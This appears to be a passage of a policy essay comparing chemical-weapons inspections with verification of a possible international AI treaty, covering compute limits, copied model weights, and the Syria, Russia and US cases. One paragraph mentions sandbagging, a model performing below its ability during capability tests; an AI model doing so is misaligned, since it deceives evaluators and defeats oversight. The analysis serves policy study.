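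The loop is not inevitable, however. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that, under a 1987 missile treaty, 30 American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The inspectors could do much of their work without seeing how the missiles were made. Inspectors cannot watch a data centre in this way, because its operators can send a finished model out over a cable.

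Managed access was meant to solve this problem for chemicals, but it would be harder to apply to AI. A chemical plant can log off its computers because the inspectors are looking for a molecule, whereas inspectors at a data centre would be there to examine the computers. The operator could still hide the names of projects, the customers and the code, but the inspectors would need some other reason to trust the totals it gave them.

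Hardware that attests to its own use, such as Al Ramiah and colleagues' sealed processors, might provide one. Such a system needs what Daley calls "filterability", which means that the evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else and the inspected country can check what left the building. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but Daley says it is still conjecture whether the method would work against a hostile state.

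*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic. It concludes that countries cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Countries would install simple verification devices in data centres and build a shared data centre, checked by both sides, to process sensitive records without exposing them. The plan assumes that AI will do secret military and intelligence work, so it does not depend on countries keeping that work out of the monitored data centres. The paper is much less optimistic about detailed rules for AI inside weapons.

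Both sides would have to trust the devices. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a rival needs to know how a device works before trusting it, but that this knowledge also makes the device easier to tamper with. The only way to find out whether engineers can solve this problem is to build prototypes and let hostile experts attack them. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended test sites for AI hardware and a "fully verifiable data center".

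Even good devices would leave some doubt. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on nuclear history to argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. That is sensible advice for Daley's loop, which depends on each side assuming the worst, but it is harder to follow if one successful cheat could change the balance of power.

### Rules that go out of date

In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. Novichok agents were not on the Convention's schedules until June 2020, when new entries covering them took effect. The attack was still illegal under the general purpose criterion, but the delay affected what countries had to declare and what inspectors looked for in routine inspections.

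Chemical weapons change slowly, so procedures for controlling them can stay useful for a long time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the Convention's 1997 procedures still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of six to 24 months.

Limits on compute would age especially fast, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it. Lamberth and Scharre cite a measurement from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, over the 27 months it took to list the Novichok agents, the compute needed would fall by a factor of

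2^(27 ÷ 9) = 8.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty rests on an estimate of a threefold fall each year, which gives a factor of about 12. A developer far below the limit at the start could therefore build a system with a forbidden level of ability by the end without breaking the rule. Reasoning models add another difficulty because, as Daley notes, they can gain new abilities from extra computing during use, with no new training run to declare.

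A rule based on an AI model's purpose would last longer than one based on its size. The international ban on blinding lasers, for example, forbids the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, regardless of how powerful they are. Lamberth and Scharre say it has worked so far. An AI treaty could similarly forbid anyone to develop a model of any size for designing nerve agents.

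Inspectors would find a rule based on purpose hard to apply because, unlike a stock of chemicals, a large training run looks much the same whatever its purpose. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect cheating to be detected later under a treaty that tries to separate good uses of computing from bad ones than under one with a simple limit. Supporters of a strict treaty worry most that a developer who means no harm will lose control of a model, and a rule based on purpose would not cover that case.

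A treaty could instead forbid certain capabilities, whatever the developer intended. Inspectors would then have to test models, and a model may perform below its ability. Harack and colleagues list this behaviour, called sandbagging, among the open problems in evaluation.

An AI treaty could combine these approaches, as the Convention does. A general rule would cover cases nobody foresaw, and inspectors would use a compute limit to decide where to look. The limit could fall automatically each year, so that governments would not have to renegotiate it, but each cut would bring smaller data centres under the treaty. Harack and colleagues planned for this by assuming that algorithms would improve rapidly and that training runs would be spread over many small sites. Their proposal might still work in those conditions, but countries would have to put verification devices in a great many buildings.

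### Copies that nobody can find

Inspectors watched the destruction of the world's declared chemical weapons, but if they watched a country delete an AI model, they could not be sure the model was gone. Its weights, the file of numbers that training produces, can be copied in minutes or hours, so the country could have kept another copy.

A hidden copy of a model is also more useful than a hidden chemical shell, because a country that keeps one copy still has the whole model, while a country that keeps 1% of its chemical weapons has only 1% of its arsenal. The country still needs chips to run the model, and many chips to serve thousands of users at once, but far fewer than it needed for training.

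Many powerful models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Lamberth and Scharre found that open equivalents of two OpenAI systems, the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E, appeared after 14 and 15 months. Meta tried to restrict access to its LLaMA model in 2023, but somebody leaked it on an internet forum. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models come from China and are only months behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek-V3, which took more compute to train than the institute's draft would allow, has been free to download since 2024. A treaty could stop its developer from training a larger model, but it could not recall the copies people have already downloaded.

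The Chemical Weapons Convention works even though chemists know how to produce sarin, because a country that wants an arsenal still has to buy tonnes of chemicals and build a plant. Model weights are closer to the finished product than to a recipe, because whoever has the file can skip training, the most expensive step.

For this reason, Lamberth and Scharre think the best time to control AI through compute is during training. An inspection that finds an illegal run after the model has been copied comes too late. Daley therefore proposes hardware that reports during training and a quick procedure for challenging anything suspicious. This could prevent new dangerous models if governments acted before the run ended. It would not help with models that already exist, so the later a treaty was signed, the more of them would remain in circulation.

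### Paying the inspectors

An AI inspectorate would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international arms inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced staff because it limits their service to seven years. Staffing is probably the easiest of the problems to solve. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and paying that many AI specialists $1 million each would cost $100 million a year. A new organisation could also let staff stay longer than seven years.

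## What happened when states cheated or refused

Supporters and critics of an AI treaty both cite the Convention's record. Inspectors have overseen the destruction of tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agents, but Syria kept using poison gas for years after it joined. This record leaves open whether inspections can restrain a government that is determined to cheat or has powerful allies.

### The inspection nobody has asked for

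The Convention's main tool against hidden weapons is the challenge inspection, in which inspectors can visit any site at short notice. No member requested one between 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor did any member request an investigation of alleged use, a separate procedure for suspected attacks.

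Members have asked for less confrontational missions instead. OPCW teams have worked in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain on cases involving the use or threatened use of poisons. In a technical assistance visit, for example, a government invites experts to collect or check samples on its own territory. The government can have a poison identified without formally accusing anyone, but the visit does not give inspectors access to the suspect's country.

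Fear of a failed accusation probably also discourages states from requesting challenge inspections. A state may have five days to clear out an undeclared site, and if inspectors then found nothing, the accuser would look foolish. A public accusation carries less risk because inspectors don't check it. In November 2018 the US ambassador to the OPCW said that Iran had failed to declare a plant for filling aerial bombs and was still trying to obtain banned munitions, according to The Algemeiner's *US Ambassador* (2018). The United States never requested a challenge inspection to prove it.

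An accuser might also fear that the accused state would retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's military sites. It is hard to know how much this fear matters, because governments rarely explain why they did not request an inspection.

Another explanation, from Andersson Sundén and colleagues, is that states do not request challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. The patron could not easily block the inspection, because that takes 31 of the Executive Council's 41 votes. But it could block serious punishment afterwards, so an accuser may see little point in taking the risk.

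Many members are also poorly prepared to receive inspectors. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 had not told the OPCW which airport or other entry point a team should use, and 20 had not given it usable information about visas. Such gaps could cause serious delays in a procedure that gives as little as 12 hours' notice.

### Syria

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, during its civil war, after poison gas attacks on opposition-held areas. President Bashar al-Assad's government agreed to give up its chemical weapons under American and Russian pressure and to avoid American air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

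Syria's declared stockpile was gone by the end of 2014. Inspectors have also confirmed that all 27 production facilities Syria declared have been destroyed, according to an OPCW progress report (2026).

The declaration was incomplete, however. Assad's government said it had chemical weapons at 26 locations, but the OPCW believed there were about 100 more, according to *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026). From 2014 onwards, inspectors also listed 26 gaps and inconsistencies in what Syria had told them, some involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions. They could not make the government explain these, and by March 2026 they had resolved only seven.

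The attacks also continued. In April 2018, a gas cylinder dropped from a helicopter killed about 43 people and injured more than 500 in the town of Douma, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020). Two months later, the Conference of the States Parties told the OPCW to start identifying who carried out chemical attacks in Syria.

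In 2020 investigators blamed Assad's government for two sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out that Syria had supposedly given up all its sarin before the attacks, so it must have hidden some or made more. In January 2026, more than nine years after the event, the investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

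Russia, Syria's military ally, denied that the government had used chemical weapons. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) reports that tougher measures against Syria failed at the UN Security Council, where Russia had a veto.

In April 2021 the OPCW's members imposed a penalty of their own by suspending Syria's right to vote, stand for the Executive Council or hold office in the organisation. No member had been penalised this way before, Newsday reports. The suspension had little effect on Assad's government. Later that year the OPCW's Director-General said Syria had met none of the conditions for getting its rights back. Syria was also refusing one inspector a visa, so the OPCW would not send the team, according to Daily Sabah.

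Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors look for what the old one had hidden. In the year to March 2026, they visited 20 locations and interviewed experts from the old weapons programme. The government also gave the inspectors more than 50,000 pages of documents. Samples from one undeclared site contained a chemical warfare agent, and samples from another showed signs of nerve agents.

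In May 2026 the OPCW announced that its team had found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions in Syria, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to SpaceWar's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August. By then the OPCW had restored Syria's voting rights.

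Inspectors can lose evidence even when a government is helping them. In August 2025, Assad's former experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The inspectors asked the new authorities to leave the cylinders in place, but had to postpone their visit because the area was unsafe. When they arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said someone had removed them a month earlier and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors found only some parts that may have come from the cylinders.

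Inspections got rid of the weapons Syria admitted to having, which probably left Assad with a smaller arsenal. But Syria declared those weapons under the threat of air strikes, and inspectors couldn't search properly for the rest until Assad fell.

### Russia

Russia is better protected than Syria was, because it has its own veto at the Security Council. After the Novichok poisoning in Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited OPCW experts to the scene instead of requesting a challenge inspection in Russia. The experts confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, but it was not their job to say who had used it. Russia denies responsibility and was still sending the OPCW diplomatic notes about the case in February 2026.

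The accusations from Ukraine mostly concern CS, a type of tear gas. The Convention allows police to use it but bans it as a method of warfare. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026) reports that, according to Western intelligence, Russian troops use it to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches and then shoot them in the open. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022 of Russian forces using munitions filled with tear gas or other toxic chemicals. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of using such weapons itself.

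OPCW experts made three technical assistance visits to Ukraine and reported on them between November 2024 and June 2025. After the second visit, the OPCW (2025) reported that two laboratories had separately found CS or related compounds in every grenade Ukraine had collected from the dugouts. They also found traces in soil and plants nearby. Russia questioned whether Ukraine had kept the samples secure, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, but the OPCW's experts were satisfied that it had.

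The 2018 decision that lets the OPCW name perpetrators covers only Syria, and members would have to take a new decision to extend it to Ukraine. Ukraine has therefore investigated for itself. In November 2026 it sent members a 79-page report on an attack in September 2024. Ukraine says a Russian drone dropped a gas grenade into a trench. OPCW-approved laboratories confirmed that samples from the scene contained CS, a tear gas, but laboratory tests cannot show who dropped it. Russia's envoy said the report relied on a fabricated social media post (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked for the OPCW's procedures to be used to identify the perpetrators.

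Russia has suffered diplomatically. In November 2023 it lost its seat on the Executive Council for the first time in the OPCW's history, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023). UNN's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026) reports that it failed to win a seat for the fourth year running in November 2026, with only 46 votes. Russia is still a member of the Convention, however, and the accusations from Ukraine have continued.

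### The United States

A government can weaken inspections even if it has no chemical weapons to hide. The 1998 US law implementing the Convention allows the president to refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country, according to the text on GovInfo, the US government's document service. Under the Convention, refusing an inspection takes a three-quarters majority of the Council.

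OpenJurist's *22 USC 6725* requires the US government to obtain a criminal search warrant if the owner of a site does not consent to a challenge inspection. To get one, the government must show a judge probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. When the Senate approved the Convention in 1997, it insisted that no sample collected in the United States could go to a laboratory abroad. The OPCW could still use approved American laboratories, but a country that had accused the United States might not trust their results.

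The same national security exception could ruin an AI treaty. Many of the most advanced data centres are in the United States, and some may do military or intelligence work. If the US president could close those sites to inspectors, China would probably demand the same right.

### Inspections without an accuser

Wasil concludes from cases like these that international inspectors provide valuable information, but that enforcement depends on the major powers. He compares Syria with Iran. After whistleblowers exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in the early 2000s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Iran had broken its treaty obligations. The Security Council backed sanctions, which led to a 2015 deal limiting the programme. The United States pulled out three years later, and the deal became much weaker.

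The Iranian case shows that detection can lead to enforcement when the permanent members of the Security Council agree. That would be hard to repeat under an AI treaty if the violator were the United States or China, because each has a veto. Wasil still thinks an agreement could be useful, and that it would only have to last long enough for researchers to learn how to control advanced AI.

Because governments are reluctant to accuse each other, Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual patterns in data on computing to trigger challenge inspections automatically. For example, a data centre might trigger one by using far more electricity than its declared work required.

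Automatic inspections would help when states suspect cheating but none formally requests one. They would also be less insulting than inspections demanded by a rival, so a government might find them easier to accept. If it refused one, everyone would know it had broken a rule it had agreed to in advance.

But an automatic trigger would not have solved the main problem in Syria or Ukraine, because neither case lacked an accuser. OPCW inspectors had been reporting gaps in Syria's declaration since 2014, and dozens of governments have publicly accused Russia. A trigger would not have got the OPCW's inspector a Syrian visa or removed Russia's veto. It also would not override a law like the American one, and a judge might not accept an unusual electricity bill as probable cause.

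False alarms could also undermine the system. Suppose software checks 1,000 data centres once a week and wrongly flags one check in every thousand. It would order

1,000 × 52 × 0.001 = 52

needless inspections a year, or about a quarter of the number of industry inspections that the OPCW carried out in 2025. Governments could reduce that number by making the trigger less sensitive, but it would then miss more cheating. They would also have to agree on the setting, and each would know which one suited its own data centres.

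The trigger would work better if states also agreed on the penalties in advance, so that they didn't have to argue about punishment after every violation. Daley suggests penalties that increase with the seriousness of the breach, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to the other side's markets. Governments would still have to carry out the penalties, and they might hesitate if their own companies would lose money.

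### Finding out in time

The bombs that inspectors found in Syria in 2026 could still be destroyed, more than 12 years after Assad's government should have declared them. If inspectors found an AI violation after the model had been copied, they would have, in Daley's words, "information, not a warning". Other countries could still respond by stopping chip sales to the violator or preparing their defences, but they could not undo the training.

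Even a challenge inspection might be too slow, given the five days that can pass before inspectors get in. At the daily speed calculated earlier for H100 chips, the number needed to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in that time is

10^24 ÷ (4.28 × 10^19 × 5) ≈ 4,700.

On a cluster larger than this, an illegal run started when the warning came could finish before inspectors entered. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need 23 days, so inspectors could stop the run if someone noticed it within about the first two weeks.

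Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies can find secret data centres with 10,000 H100s. If they are right, the most dangerous hidden clusters may be those with about 5,000 to 10,000 chips, which could be small enough to escape notice and fast enough to finish before inspectors arrived.
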